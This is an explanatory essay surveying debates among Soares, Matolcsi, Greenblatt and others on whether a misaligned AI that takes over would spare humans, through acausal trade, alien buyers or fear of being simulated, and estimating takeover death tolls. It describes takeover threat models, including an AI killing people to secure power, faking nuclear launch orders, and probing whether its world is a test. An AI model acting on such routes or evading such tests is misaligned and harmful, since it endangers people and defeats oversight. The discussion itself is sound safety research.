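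Matolcsi quotes a calculation that Soares made on this basis. Suppose that humanity would have succeeded only if 75 quantum events, each with even odds, had all turned out in its favor. The branches where that happened have about 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total weight, or 2.6 × 10⁻²³. If the reachable universe contains 10²¹ stars, survivors who gave away everything they had could offer the AI the equivalent of about a fortieth of a star. Even with ten times as many stars, they could offer only about a quarter of a star.

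A single star is also much less than survivors would need to offer. On the earlier figures, an AI that waits a month to build shelters loses well over ten billion stars. If success was *n* coin tosses away and the survivors spend a fraction *f* of their resources, an AI whose goals are linear in resources should accept only if

*f* × 2⁻ⁿ > *c*

This gives the largest number of tosses at which survivors could still afford each purchase.

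| What the survivors buy | What the AI gives up | Most tosses, if they spend everything | Most tosses, if they spend a millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star, given to humans later | 10⁻²¹ | 69 | 49 |
| Time to scan everyone | 10⁻¹² | 39 | 19 |
| Shelters, with a month's delay | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 35 | 15 |
| A livable Earth, with a year's delay | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 32 | 12 |

If a fifth of the branches succeed instead, the survivors would need less than a billionth of their resources to buy a livable Earth in all the others.

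Soares argues that a 20% chance of success for humanity may reflect our uncertainty about an outcome that is the same in nearly every branch, rather than success in 20% of branches. For example, you might give a 50% chance that the trillionth digit of pi is even, but the digit is the same in every branch. The difficulty of alignment and the competence of today's institutions may likewise have already settled humanity's outcome in nearly every branch. If an AI did take over, the most likely explanation would be that humanity had also failed in almost every other branch that shares our recent past.

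Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that the world isn't that predictable. An attack on Taiwan could halt the production of advanced chips, or an illness could take an important researcher away from work for months. They also used Soares's own career as a counterexample. Quantum events decades ago affected which sperm reached which egg, and so whether Soares or a sibling was born. If his work lowers the risk of takeover by even one part in ten billion, a single early quantum event could have changed the risk by that much, and 75 well-chosen events should change it by much more.

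Soares largely accepted this for events 50 years ago, since 75 of them could change who was born. He said he chose 2⁻⁷⁵ as the point at which survivors could no longer buy a star, not as an estimate of humanity's odds. His best guess was still that a doomed world would need more than 75 such events to save it now, though he hadn't thought about it in detail. He thought the odds were far worse for people who can already hear the factories coming.

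The reply based on his career works against the figure of 2⁻⁷⁵, but odds of one in ten billion would still be very poor. At those odds, the survivors would have to give up a fifth of their universe in exchange for shelters, and even their whole universe wouldn't be enough for a livable Earth.

### Starting the clock earlier

Matolcsi sees no reason to count only the branches that split off recently. People in a branch that split off two centuries ago are still human, and in 1824 humanity may have had a good chance of survival, even if it has almost none now. Counting these older branches could enormously increase the weight of the branches where humanity survives.

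But people in a branch that split off in 1824 would share no living relatives or friends with anyone alive today. Soares described this as a trade-off between being able to help and wanting to. People in a branch that split off last year would remember us and badly want to save us, but their branch has probably failed too. The earlier the split, the more branches survive, but their people have less reason to care about us in particular and many more failed worlds to look after.

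Distant survivors would also have to work out whom to save. They can imagine countless civilisations that might have arisen and failed, but few of these exist in branches with much weight. Soares compared the problem to studying gas that somebody compressed into one corner of a box long ago. You could easily invent a plausible arrangement of the molecules today, but almost none of the arrangements you invented would return to that corner if you ran time backwards.

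Each bit of uncertainty about which civilisation was real halves what the survivors can offer us. With 50 bits, there are 2⁵⁰ equally plausible civilisations, and if the survivors divide their payment among all of them, each gets about 10⁻¹⁵ of it. Survivors who held a billionth of the weight and spent everything could then offer us only 10⁻²⁴ of a universe, which is less than a star. Soares thought the uncertainty might be more than 50 bits and wouldn't be surprised by 1,000.

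They would face the same problem with the AIs. Soares noted that the AI in one failed branch might want paperclips and the AI in another might want giant gold obelisks. If the survivors thought a hundred goals equally likely and split their payment evenly among them, each AI would get 1% of it.

How serious this problem is depends on how well a superintelligence could reconstruct histories it can't observe, which nobody knows. The problem is smaller if the branches split recently, because the survivors would have records of the same people, companies and AI designs. But Soares thinks those branches are the least likely to have succeeded. Matolcsi thinks the problem disappears if survivors simulate AI takeovers and reward the AIs that show mercy.

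### Mutual insurance

A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging shows why survivors might pay even though they have already won and seem to have nothing to gain. Someone who can predict your behaviour tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks you for $5. On tails, he gives you $1 million, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. If the coin has already come up heads, you lose $5 by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth nearly $500,000 on average, so an agent that follows whichever policy looked best before it knew the result will pay.

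Greenblatt applies this to whole civilisations. Many, human or alien, may build superintelligence without knowing whether they will keep control of it. All of them could benefit if those that kept control paid the AIs that had defeated the others for sparing them. They would not need a signed agreement now, as long as each would pay if it succeeded and others could predict that it would.

Suppose each successful civilisation spends a millionth of its resources on this, and one in a thousand succeeds. Together they then spend about a billionth of a universe on each failed civilisation, which is five times what the AI would lose from a year's delay. Greenblatt thinks one in a thousand is pessimistic. Even if alignment turned out to be very difficult, he would expect more than one in a thousand of the civilisations that looked about as competent as ours to stay in control. He estimated that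 30% would do so in the worst tenth of cases.

When Soares worked through the proposal, he reduced the payment by a further factor of a thousand to account for distance, transaction costs and outbidding competitors. This leaves a trillionth of a universe, which is roughly what the AI would lose by taking time to scan everyone, but only a twentieth of what it would lose from a month's delay. The insured population would then survive only as uploads, unless the successful civilisations paid more. If they offered a thousandth of their resources instead of a millionth, the payment would again be enough for the AI to spare Earth.

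One of Soares's other objections was that nearly all the civilisations might fail at alignment together. If alignment is too hard for any species as competent as ours, a pool of such species would contain almost nobody able to pay. He thought joining the pool might then be hardly better than relying on all the branches of human history since about 12,000 years ago.

Soares argued that more competent civilisations would have little reason to join an insurance pool with humanity, just as people don't share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a huge throat tumour. Greenblatt answered that the smoker could have joined at the age of ten, and that humanity is still in that position because it doesn't yet know whether it will succeed. Soares suspected that a competent civilisation would already know enough about itself to see that it didn't need such weak partners. It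 could use its resources for better insurance, such as a deal with any AI that a small group of its own rebels might have launched.

Another commenter thought Soares had the wrong decision-maker in mind. If humanity succeeds at alignment, the aligned AI it builds would make the deal on its behalf, and that AI could reason as well as any alien's. Its partners could take into account everything about our history but agree to ignore how hard alignment turned out to be, much as the person in the thought experiment ignores the result of the toss. They would then value our promise according to our chance of success before anyone knew how hard alignment was. This commenter put a 30% chance on humanity substantially surviving a misaligned AI through some kind of insurance, if nothing that took fewer resources had already saved it.

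Even if insurers paid an AI to spare humans, they might not buy the outcome we want. Soares, for example, worried that aliens might pay for every human to have freedom and a budget of wishes, which many people might not survive.

Greenblatt himself raised another problem, which is timing. Sparing humans requires the most sacrifice during and just after the takeover, when the AI may not yet be able to predict what distant civilisations will do. If those civilisations know that the AI's early choices don't depend on what they do, they have no reason to pay for those choices. The AI could spare people until it worked out whether anyone would pay, but by then it would already have made most of the sacrifice. Or it might kill everyone before it became sure of payment. Greenblatt thought a well-specified commitment from humanity might help, though other branches or aliens would have to make similar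 ones.

The insurance argument makes survival more likely, because the payers would have to give up only a small part of what they own. The size of the increase depends on whether the AI reasons this way soon enough and whether civilisations fail independently. The payment for sparing humans also has to be the best offer the AI gets. Soares asked why an AI's distant trading partners would spend their resources on saving humans when they could buy so many other things.

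### Alien buyers

An AI could also sell humans to aliens that it meets directly. Soares thinks an AI that killed everyone might first scan people's brains and keep the scans in case an advanced civilisation wanted to buy them. The aliens might then give the scanned people somewhere to live. He thinks that if humans built a friendly AI and later met an AI that had wiped out its makers, they would do the same for those makers.

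The AI gives the aliens the scans in exchange for matter and energy that it can turn into paperclips, so this trade needs no acausal reasoning. The aliens would have to live close enough for the AI to reach them eventually, care about a species they had never met, and control enough resources to trade. The AI would also have to think of the trade before it destroyed what it could offer them.

The AI should make and keep the scans if the chance of finding a buyer, multiplied by the price, is greater than what it gives up to do so. Suppose it would lose a trillionth of its resources by scanning everyone, and it puts the chance of a sale at 1%. It would need to expect a price of at least a ten-billionth of its resources, or about two galaxies. If it could make the scans without slowing down, almost any price would be enough. It would want about 400 galaxies to keep Earth livable in the hope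 of a sale.

Scans would therefore be easier to trade than living people. The AI could store them for billions of years until it met aliens, while a living population would need looking after the whole time. Most aliens kind enough to rescue us might also be satisfied with scans, in which case the AI would have no reason to keep any bodies alive. One commenter pointed out, however, that aliens might offer more for living humans if they believed that a person survives only if her body does.

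The same commenter noted that other bidders might want human minds for purposes we would find horrifying, and that an AI that cared only about the price would sell to them as readily as to kind aliens.

Soares thinks that people who hope for rescue by trade should talk about these aliens rather than distant partners whom the AI can never meet. Both hopes depend on somebody kind being willing to pay, but trade with the distant partners also requires that they and the AI predict each other's choices. When Soares says that AI will kill everyone, he is often happy to add that it might sell your brain scan to aliens. But he doesn't think he should have to say so every time, just as someone who advises you to wear a seatbelt doesn't have to mention theories on which nobody ever really dies.

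### Cooperation with unknown minds

Evidential cooperation in large worlds, an idea Caspar Oesterheld introduced in 2017, doesn't depend on a particular party offering the AI a deal. It starts from evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken. Suppose the universe is so large that it contains many agents who reason much as you do but want different things. If you decide to help them, that is evidence that they have decided to help you. You can't affect them, and you don't need to know who they are.

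Let *c* be what an agent gives up by being considerate, and *B* the total benefit to all the other agents' goals. If its own decision raises the chance that each of the others is considerate too by *ρ*, and everyone shares the benefits equally, the agent should expect to gain about *ρB*. It should be considerate if

*ρB* > *c*

The number of agents doesn't affect the result, because a larger group has more helpers but divides their help among more goals. The result depends on finding favours that take little from the giver and are worth a great deal to many others. If *ρ* is 0.1%, the favour must be worth more than a thousand times as much to the others as the giver loses by doing it.

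Sparing an inhabited planet could be such a favour. The AI would lose less than a billionth of its resources, and many naturally evolved civilisations might care a great deal about whether other species survive. This would sway the AI only if it believed that the universe contains a great many similar reasoners. Enough of the power among them must also belong to agents that care about species like ours, and the AI must see its own choice as evidence about what those agents do.

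The last belief may be the hardest to justify. The agents that reason most like a misaligned AI may be other misaligned AIs, which may not want to save anyone. The agents that want to save species like ours may be aligned AIs and their makers, whose reasoning could differ from the AI's in the way that matters. An AI might also conclude that most agents would prefer something else, such as scans instead of living people, or more resources for their own goals. And an AI that considered only what its actions cause would ignore the argument.

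The commenter who gave insurance a 30% chance also gave a 15% chance that humans would survive through something like evidential cooperation, and another 10% for schemes that look similar but differ in substance. The commenter called these rough guesses. Mitchell Porter, who commented on Matolcsi's proposal, distrusted this whole way of thinking. He compared it to particle physics before 2012, when physicists correctly expected to find the Higgs boson but also wrote thousands of papers about accompanying new particles that were not found.

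## Could doubt about being in a simulation make an AI spare humans?

An AI that had just taken over might not be sure that its world was real. A far more advanced civilisation could have simulated that world, including the humans, to see how the AI would treat them. If the AI thought the civilisation would reward mercy, it might leave people alone as a precaution, even if it cared nothing for them.

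### From deterrence to reward

Rolf Nelson proposed the idea in 2007 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out a calculation to 400 decimal places, and which is about to turn Earth into computing hardware to do it. In a luckier future, humans build a friendly AI instead. If the friendly AI ran simulations of rogue AIs, a real rogue AI couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of them, so it might leave Earth intact. Nelson gave the plan a low but non-zero chance of working.

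He presented the plan as deterrence. The obvious objection is that a rogue AI could rewrite itself to ignore all such threats before it looked at the outside world, so anyone who simulated it would see that threatening it was pointless. Other participants recast the plan as cooperation, in which the rogue AI gains something by behaving well.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* briefly mentioned the idea, calling it "anthropic capture". Anthropic reasoning means reasoning about which of many possible observers you are. *Message to Any Future AI* later told the AI directly that it is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence towards humans, nested inside an unknown number of other simulations. An AI that believed this would have a reason to behave well even after escaping one of them.

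David Matolcsi also wrote partly for an AI to read. He hoped that any AI that found *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* would take it as evidence that civilisations like ours would run such simulations. He offers the AI a reward, whereas Nelson relied on deterrence, and sets out in detail what the AI would have to do to earn it.

### Matolcsi's scheme

1. Humanity solves alignment and, with the help of friendly superintelligences, spreads across a large part of the universe.
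2. It simulates many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to fool only a young AI, one just clever enough to take over its world. If computers can't manage this, humanity uses real planets under a false sky, and tiny robots keep watch while life evolves there and builds AI.
3. A misaligned AI takes over in one of these worlds. To pass the test, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave humans unharmed. It must then rewrite itself so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
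4. If the AI passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. It may use them as it likes, within limits such as not torturing sentient beings.
5. If the AI harms people, or starts testing whether its world is real before it has rewritten itself, the simulators stop it. The best it can then expect is a server to run on.

Nobody can step in to help humans in a real world that an AI has taken over. They survive only if the AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation and spares them as a precaution. Despite his title, Matolcsi says this involves no trick, because people in worlds that avoided a takeover really do give up resources for the rescue.

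Soares had argued that even if an AI agreed to give humans something, they couldn't specify what they wanted. Matolcsi thinks his scheme avoids this problem because the AI would only have to predict what the simulators will reward, much as it learns during training to predict what its human raters will reward. He wants it to leave people alive and prevent new catastrophes with as little interference as possible, not to design an ideal future.

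He also suggests reducing the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed during the takeover. He would give it two planets for any human population that it permanently left alive and free, and two if it killed everyone but ran uploads whose experiences were like those of living people. He would add up to ten for improvements to Earth that the inhabitants didn't really object to.

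This scale of rewards could lead an AI to keep people as uploads instead of keeping Earth livable. On the earlier figures, an AI gives up about 200 times as much to preserve Earth as to scan everyone, but Matolcsi would reward it only five times as much. Suppose the simulators raised all the rewards in proportion until scanning people was just worth it to an AI that values resources linearly. They would have to raise the rewards to about fifty times that level before the AI preferred to keep Earth livable.

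### When mercy is the better bet

Let *p* be the AI's probability that it is in a simulation, *C* what it gives up by sparing humans if its world is real, and *R* the reward if it isn't. For an AI that values planets linearly, mercy is the better bet when

*pR* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which is the same as

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *R*)

If sparing Earth means giving up one planet and the reward is ten, the AI should spare it whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. It doesn't have to think that it is probably in a simulation.

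| What the AI gives up if its world is real | Reward if it is in a simulation | Mercy is better if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 planet | 1 planet | 1/2 |
| 1 planet | 2 planets | 1/3 |
| 1 planet | 10 planets | 1/11 |
| 1 planet | 100 planets | 1/101 |
| A year's delay (about 200 billion planets, at one per star) | 10 planets | 99.999999995% |
| A year's delay | Ten times what the delay loses | 1/11 |

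The last two rows matter most, because an AI that left Earth livable would probably lose far more through delay than the planet is worth, so offering it ten planets would be far too little. Matolcsi proposes finding out how much a simulated AI expects to lose, then promising it considerably more. He thinks a year's delay would cause the AI to lose at most one part in 100 million of the reachable universe, even if expanding aliens were claiming territory in the meantime, and that people would readily give up one part in ten million, which is again a reward of ten to one.

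An AI that disliked risk would be much easier to persuade. Suppose its preferences are logarithmic and it values a server at a billionth of a planet. In a simulation, sparing humans would multiply its resources by ten billion. In the real world, a year's delay would reduce them by about two parts in ten billion. The AI should therefore spare humans if it saw even a one-in-100-billion chance that it was in a simulation. An AI that liked all-or-nothing gambles would be much harder to persuade, and one that placed no value on anything smaller than a galaxy would ignore ten planets.

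Matolcsi thought humans could ask for even more from an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish some limited task. The simulators would guarantee the AI's survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans, give it a 50% chance of surviving if it only spared humans, and give it at most a 25% chance if it needlessly harmed them. As long as sparing humans didn't endanger the AI in the real world, sparing them would be safer than harming them, however small *p* was.

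Greenblatt replied that if this kind of AI gave in so easily, other simulators would make demands on it too, and humans would have to compete with them for whatever it gave away. Matolcsi accepted that this made the larger bargain less likely.

### Why the promise must come first

An AI that could find out whether its world was real would not need to gamble. Suppose it thinks the two possibilities equally likely. If it commits to mercy at once, it can expect to gain 4.5 planets, which is half of the ten it would receive in a simulation minus half of the one it would give up in the real world. If it could find out first and still collect the reward, it would expect to gain five, because it would spare humans only in the simulation and those in the real world would die.

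This is why Matolcsi's rules disqualify an AI that tries to find out whether it is in a simulation. The AI is not allowed to build successors clever enough to tell, begin large-scale space colonisation, or run experiments meant to strain the simulators' computers. If it breaks these rules in a simulation, it loses the ten planets, so it gains nothing by investigating first.

Once the AI has rewritten itself to include a rule against harming people, it is free to learn anything. As it spreads through space, it will become more confident that its world is real, because simulators would have little reason to create so much of it. But by then the rule will already be in place. A few days of doubt could therefore protect humans for a billion years, even though the AI didn't care about them when it adopted the rule.

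The protection would last only if the AI changed itself deeply enough. An AI that had only promised to spare humans would later see that keeping the promise brought no reward, and it would have every reason to break it. The protection would be safer if the AI, for selfish reasons, made itself want human survival for its own sake, a concern that training had failed to produce. It would then have a reason to preserve that goal.

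The AI would have to solve a version of the alignment problem to rewrite itself so reliably. Matolcsi would let it take as long as it needed, and he points out that it ought to solve this problem anyway before it builds smarter successors. But the simulators would have to tell whether the AI was working slowly or stalling. The AI would also need to be secure enough to take its time, which would be difficult if it had rivals.

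One commenter suggested that an AI might keep people alive until it was capable enough to work out whether anyone would reward it for sparing them, then kill them if no one would. By then it would already have made most of the sacrifice that sparing them required, so killing them would gain it little more than Earth's sunlight. But an AI with no concern for people would still kill them for that small gain unless something bound it to keep them alive.

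### Do the simulations add anything?

Soares at first thought Matolcsi was asking the AI to give up the whole universe, and withdrew that objection when Greenblatt corrected him. He still argued that the number of simulations made no difference. Suppose a fraction *q* of civilisations solve alignment, and each of these runs *n* simulations. An AI that adds up resources across all the worlds should be merciful when

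*qnR* > (1 − *q*)*C*

Only the total reward *nR* matters. If one civilisation in a thousand succeeds, each successful one would need to offer about a thousand planets for every planet the AI gives up by sparing Earth. It could run a hundred simulations with a reward of ten planets each, or a single simulation with a reward of a thousand.

Matolcsi agrees that this would be true of an ideal reasoner, but he doubts that the first AI to take over will be one. An AI that reasons more as people do might first consider how likely it is to be in a simulation, and take the offer seriously only if that seems very likely. Running many simulations with modest rewards would work on both kinds of AI. He expects the simulations to use few resources compared with the rewards.

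The number of simulations would also matter to an AI that cared about its own experiences and counted every copy of itself. But Soares regards the plan as a threat to such an AI, because the simulators would create copies that fare badly if they refuse to cooperate. The simulators would have no reason to create these copies if the AI was sure to refuse, so a sensible AI would always refuse. Matolcsi answers that he would treat even uncooperative AIs well enough for them to be glad he had created them. That makes the plan less of a threat, but it also means the AI has less to lose by refusing.

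Greenblatt thinks that if the AI reasons well, accurate predictions of its behaviour could replace the simulations. This would also avoid creating sentient beings just to test an AI. The plan would then be an ordinary acausal trade, with all the usual difficulties. Simulations add something beyond such a trade only if the AI is clever enough to take over and to worry about being in a simulation, but not clever enough to reason about acausal trades directly.

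### Could the AI tell that its world is real?

An AI might conclude, without running any tests, that it was in the real world. A commenter called dxu imagined a perfect reasoner that gives more weight to explanations with shorter complete descriptions. To explain its observations as coming from a simulation, it would have to describe the universe, find a civilisation in it that runs simulations, and pick out the right simulation. An explanation in which the observations came from the real world could leave out the last two steps, so it would be shorter and get more weight.

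Soares reached a similar conclusion, arguing that distant survivors couldn't tell which failed civilisations were real. If the simulators can imagine 2ᴺ equally plausible worlds, an AI should think there is only about a 2⁻ᴺ chance that they simulated the one it sees. They could make up for this only by running an impossible number of simulations and rewarding the AI in each.

Matolcsi replied that the AI is just as ignorant as the simulators about which worlds physics produces. It sees that its world's inhabitants have two eyes and that gravity has a certain strength, but it can't tell whether these details are typical of real planets or of simulated ones. The details should seem equally likely to it in either case, so they shouldn't change its estimate of the chance that it is in a simulation. Suppose half of all civilisations solve alignment, and each of those simulates two takeovers. There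 are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so a young AI should think it has a two-thirds chance of being in a simulation.

The two men failed to resolve their disagreement in public and agreed to bet $100 on the verdict of judges they both trusted. While they were working out the terms in private, Soares changed his mind. He accepted that his argument from the number of possible worlds was wrong, and that misaligned AIs should be willing to take the simulators' offer if the simulations were convincing. He was persuaded partly by a case in which the simulators watch a real alien species until it is about to lose control to an AI, and stay hidden from that AI.

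Soares then pointed out that these watchers don't need to hide. They could introduce themselves to the AI and buy the humans who made it, so he still thought the scheme amounted to selling humans to nearby aliens. Matolcsi wanted to run artificial simulations as well, because an AI might discover no friendly aliens within reach. dxu had read Soares's concession but thought the argument he now accepted still looked wrong.

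Soares's concession removes one reason to think *p* must be astronomically small. It doesn't show that *p* is above 1/11, because *p* also depends on how many civilisations solve alignment and how many of them run the simulations.

Matolcsi was confident that the simulations could be good enough, since the simulators could tamper with the AI's senses and even its thoughts. For example, if the AI calculated that humans had almost no chance of solving alignment, it would have to consider that the simulators might have planted that conclusion. He wasn't sure that such tampering would be ethical. Another commenter thought that deceiving young superintelligences was a bad plan, because mature ones would probably retaliate.

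### Simulators who want the opposite

AIs could run simulations too. One commenter imagined an AI that wipes out humanity, takes over the universe, and then simulates young AIs to reassure its earlier self that ruthlessness is safe. If AIs defeat humans in 99% of worlds, they have 99 times as many resources as humans to spend on simulations. Another commenter asked why an AI that wanted paperclips wouldn't reward simulated AIs for rewriting themselves to want paperclips too.

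Suppose a young AI thinks there is a 20% chance that it is in a simulation whose makers will give it ten planets for sparing humans, a 20% chance that it is in one whose makers will reward it for killing everyone, and a 60% chance that its world is real. If its world is real, sparing humans means giving up one planet. On average, then, sparing them gains the AI two planets from the first group and loses it 0.6 of a planet in the real world. The second group would have to offer more than seven planets to change its decision.

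Matolcsi doubts that many AIs would give up so much. An AI that values planets linearly won't trade seven of them for one, while some people would gladly trade ten to save an inhabited Earth. To give up that much, the second group would need an unusually strong interest in this particular planet. He takes more seriously the possibility that the AI would think of so many kinds of simulator that it would stop trying to please any of them. He can't rule this out, but thinks few other simulators would be as likely as the successful descendants of humans.

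### AIs that the offer cannot reach

A reward outside the simulation wouldn't motivate an AI that cares only about the world it can see. If it wants to cover this Earth with monuments, getting ten planets somewhere else won't satisfy it. Matolcsi worries especially about AIs with strong wishes about the humans around them. Such an AI might lose interest if it learned the humans were actors, or it might want to do things the simulators couldn't decently allow on any planet. He would try to negotiate a substitute, but he accepts that some AIs would refuse every compromise and destroy Earth.

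The simulators' ethics could also help an AI tell that its world is real. Matolcsi insists that everyone in a simulation, including the AI, must end up glad to have existed. He would prefer the humans in it to be actors or to have no consciousness, and would otherwise give them a good afterlife. But if humans accidentally built an AI that was permanently miserable and still wanted to go on existing, it could reason that no decent simulator would have created it, conclude that its world was real, and kill everyone. Matolcsi thinks such an AI is unlikely, and he wouldn't relax his rule to guard against it.

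An AI might not take the simulation argument seriously. Matolcsi points out that some people are shrewd about politics and deception but would never give up something tangible because of an argument about simulations. Several commenters thought he was relying on the AI being foolish in a convenient way. In their view, an AI that gave in to promises from unseen simulators would give in to anyone's promises, and would lose everything to others long before it could take over. Greenblatt answered that the offer needn't exploit any mistake, since the AI really would expect to gain resources from it. That still requires the AI to be right that somebody will provide those resources.

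### Karma tests

A 2025 LessWrong proposal for "karma tests" extends the idea to strong and weak agents in general. A strong agent has a reason to protect weaker ones if an even stronger agent may be simulating it to see how it treats them. The testers wouldn't need to be descended from humans or have any particular interest in Earth.

A commenter on Matolcsi's post had already asked whether, if an AI should worry about simulators who favour humans, people should treat crows better in case a civilisation descended from crows is testing them. Matolcsi agreed that people should treat animals well, but thought the cases were different. Future humans may remember being afraid that AI would kill their families and want to protect others in that position, whereas crows have never hoped that their descendants would reward apes for treating crows kindly.

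Karma tests also work only if nobody can be sure they are at the top level. Matolcsi noticed a similar weakness in one of his own ideas, in which people in large universes rescue those in smaller ones, hoping that people in even larger universes will do the same for them. People who discovered that their universe was the largest could no longer hope for such help, so their only reason to keep helping others would be charity.

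### Who would pay, and would they keep the promise?

Very few people would need to take part. If the survivors divided the universe equally among the eight billion people now alive, 80 people would together own one hundred-millionth of it, and 800 people would own one ten-millionth.

Matolcsi intends to give up ten planets but worries that he will change his mind. He now fears that AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up the planets seems a small sacrifice. If his friends are all safe a million years from now, he may decide that he could create more happiness by keeping the planets. He therefore wanted to commit himself in advance.

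Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research advised him to promise only that he would think the matter through afterwards, because acausal trade could be dangerous in ways that nobody yet understands. Another commenter doubted that such a promise could bind anyone, since an adult would ignore a childhood vow to spend all his money on comic books. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult probably would honour a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures. The commenter answered that people today would hardly miss such a sum because they have so little use for extra money, but people who valued every additional planet equally would feel the loss.

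The survivors might also use their resources in other ways. Habryka thought it would be much easier to recreate Earth as a reserve in a universe they already controlled than to trade with a distant AI to spare one. Another commenter suggested simulating many possible worlds, finding people who were about to die, and bringing them out to live among the survivors. These plans might satisfy someone who wants more humans to exist, but they would give an AI in the real world no reason to spare the people living there.

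If the AI puts the chance that the simulators will keep their promise at *k*, it should be merciful only when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *kR*)

If the AI would get ten planets for giving up one, the probability *p* of being in a simulation has to be at least 1/11 when the reward is certain and 1/6 when the reward has a 50% chance of being given, which is still modest. If the AI thinks that chance is only 1%, it would have to be 91% sure that it was in a simulation. After the discussion, Matolcsi weakened his pledge. He now says that if humanity wins and he lives to see it, he will remember how frightening it was not to know, and he will argue for the scheme and help fund it unless a serious new objection has appeared.

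## How many people would survive a takeover?

Concern for humans, compensation from outside and doubt about being in a simulation could each give an AI a reason to spare people, and each could fail. In 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt took these possibilities into account and guessed that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance that everyone would. He called this low-effort work on a very speculative topic, but he gave the figures behind his estimates, so we can see which figures matter most.

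### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt considers three ways a takeover could kill people. The AIs' industry could make Earth uninhabitable, the AIs could want people dead or drastically altered, or killing people could help the AIs take or keep power.

For industry, he starts with an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either because they care or because someone will pay them. He thinks there is a 20% chance that this motivation isn't enough, because the AIs are impatient, are racing each other, or never get round to acting on it. The chance that it protects people is therefore

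0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

which he rounds to 70%. He also allows a 30% chance that the motivation is large, meaning that the AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources. A large motivation would probably overcome the obstacles, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which raises the result to 72%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, and that adds a little more. He ends up with about a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

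| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| AIs that want people dead or altered | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or 22% if they are independent, and Greenblatt rounds the total to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die. His other figures roughly support this. With extinction left out, they imply that the takeover kills about 21% of people on average, industry about 16% and hostile AIs about 4%, so about 64% of people would survive all three. Expected deaths are then

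0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

or about four billion people. This is an average over very different futures, so it doesn't mean that Greenblatt thinks half of humanity is the likeliest death toll.

### Killing in order to win

A slight concern for humans does almost nothing to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. Suppose an AI sets the value of winning at 1 and gives human survival a weight of *ε*. If killing everyone would raise its chance of winning by Δ, it gains about Δ by killing them and loses about *ε*. It therefore kills them whenever

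Δ > *ε*

An AI that gave humans a weight of one part in a billion would kill everyone if doing so raised its chances of taking over by more than one in a billion. With a weight of a thousandth, which Greenblatt counts as large, it would still kill everyone for an increase of more than a tenth of a percentage point. It would need a weight of at least 5% to reject a plan that killed everyone but raised its chances from 90% to 95%. This is why Greenblatt thinks only a concern for humans that was among the AI's top priorities could greatly reduce these deaths.

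Once the AI has taken over, it gives up very little by sheltering the survivors, so a concern for humans with the same weight of one part in a billion is enough to make it do so. An AI could release a virus that killed most of humanity and then look after the survivors without any change in its values.

How many people die therefore depends on how useful killing would be to the AI. In the discussion under the Redwood Research notes, one commenter argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would face missile strikes, sabotage and rival AIs, and that once robots could run its infrastructure, it could remove all these threats at once with an engineered virus. Greenblatt replied that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that mass killing could provoke a stronger response from the survivors. In AI 2027's scenario, the AI gains power gradually. Killing people early would only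 have added risk, and by the end, killing them hardly affected the AI's chances of success.

Critics objected that the leaders of a coup want subjects to rule over, whereas an AI wouldn't need any. Greenblatt pointed out that some governments get their revenue from minerals and need very few of their citizens, but a critic answered that even those governments need foreign buyers, who may impose sanctions after a massacre. An AI that could run its own economy would need neither subjects nor foreign buyers, so it would have neither reason for restraint. It might still need human allies for a while, though, and killing 90% of people might not help it much more than killing 30%.

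Another commenter worried that an AI could start a nuclear war by hacking military systems or faking launch orders, as long as it had enough robots to rebuild afterwards. Greenblatt thought a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity, and he saw no strong argument that the resulting nuclear winter would kill far more. The commenter accepted that his information on nuclear winter was probably out of date. But if several AIs were competing, each would have reason to strike first, and failed takeover attempts could kill many people before any AI succeeded.

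### Nearly everyone or hardly anyone

John Clark Levin likes some of Greenblatt's approach but thinks intermediate death tolls are less likely than Greenblatt does. He expects a superintelligence to kill either relatively few people or all of them. He puts 63% on fewer than 1% of people dying, 29% on extinction or the survival of a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, and 8% on anything in between. These figures include futures without a takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die.

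The 89% estimate seems to depend on the assumption that almost every takeover kills more than 1% of people. If takeovers make up the 37% of cases in which that many die, and the intermediate cases kill half of humanity on average, the expected death toll is (29 + 4)/37, or 89% of humanity. If another ten percentage points were takeovers that killed hardly anyone, the expected toll would fall to about 70%.

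Levin's main argument is that people would fight back. Humans who learned that the oceans were about to boil would resist desperately, and they would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He adds that societies can absorb a lot of damage until their defences fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He also compares takeovers to airliner accidents. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce a crash that only some passengers survive.

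The comparison with airliners is weak because passengers all suffer the same crash, while people live scattered across every continent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilisation doesn't imply extinction, because an AI process that destroyed the world's institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors. Levin expects a superintelligence to become capable of killing humanity many times over, which partly answers this argument. But a superintelligence would also need a reason to hunt down people who no longer threatened it.

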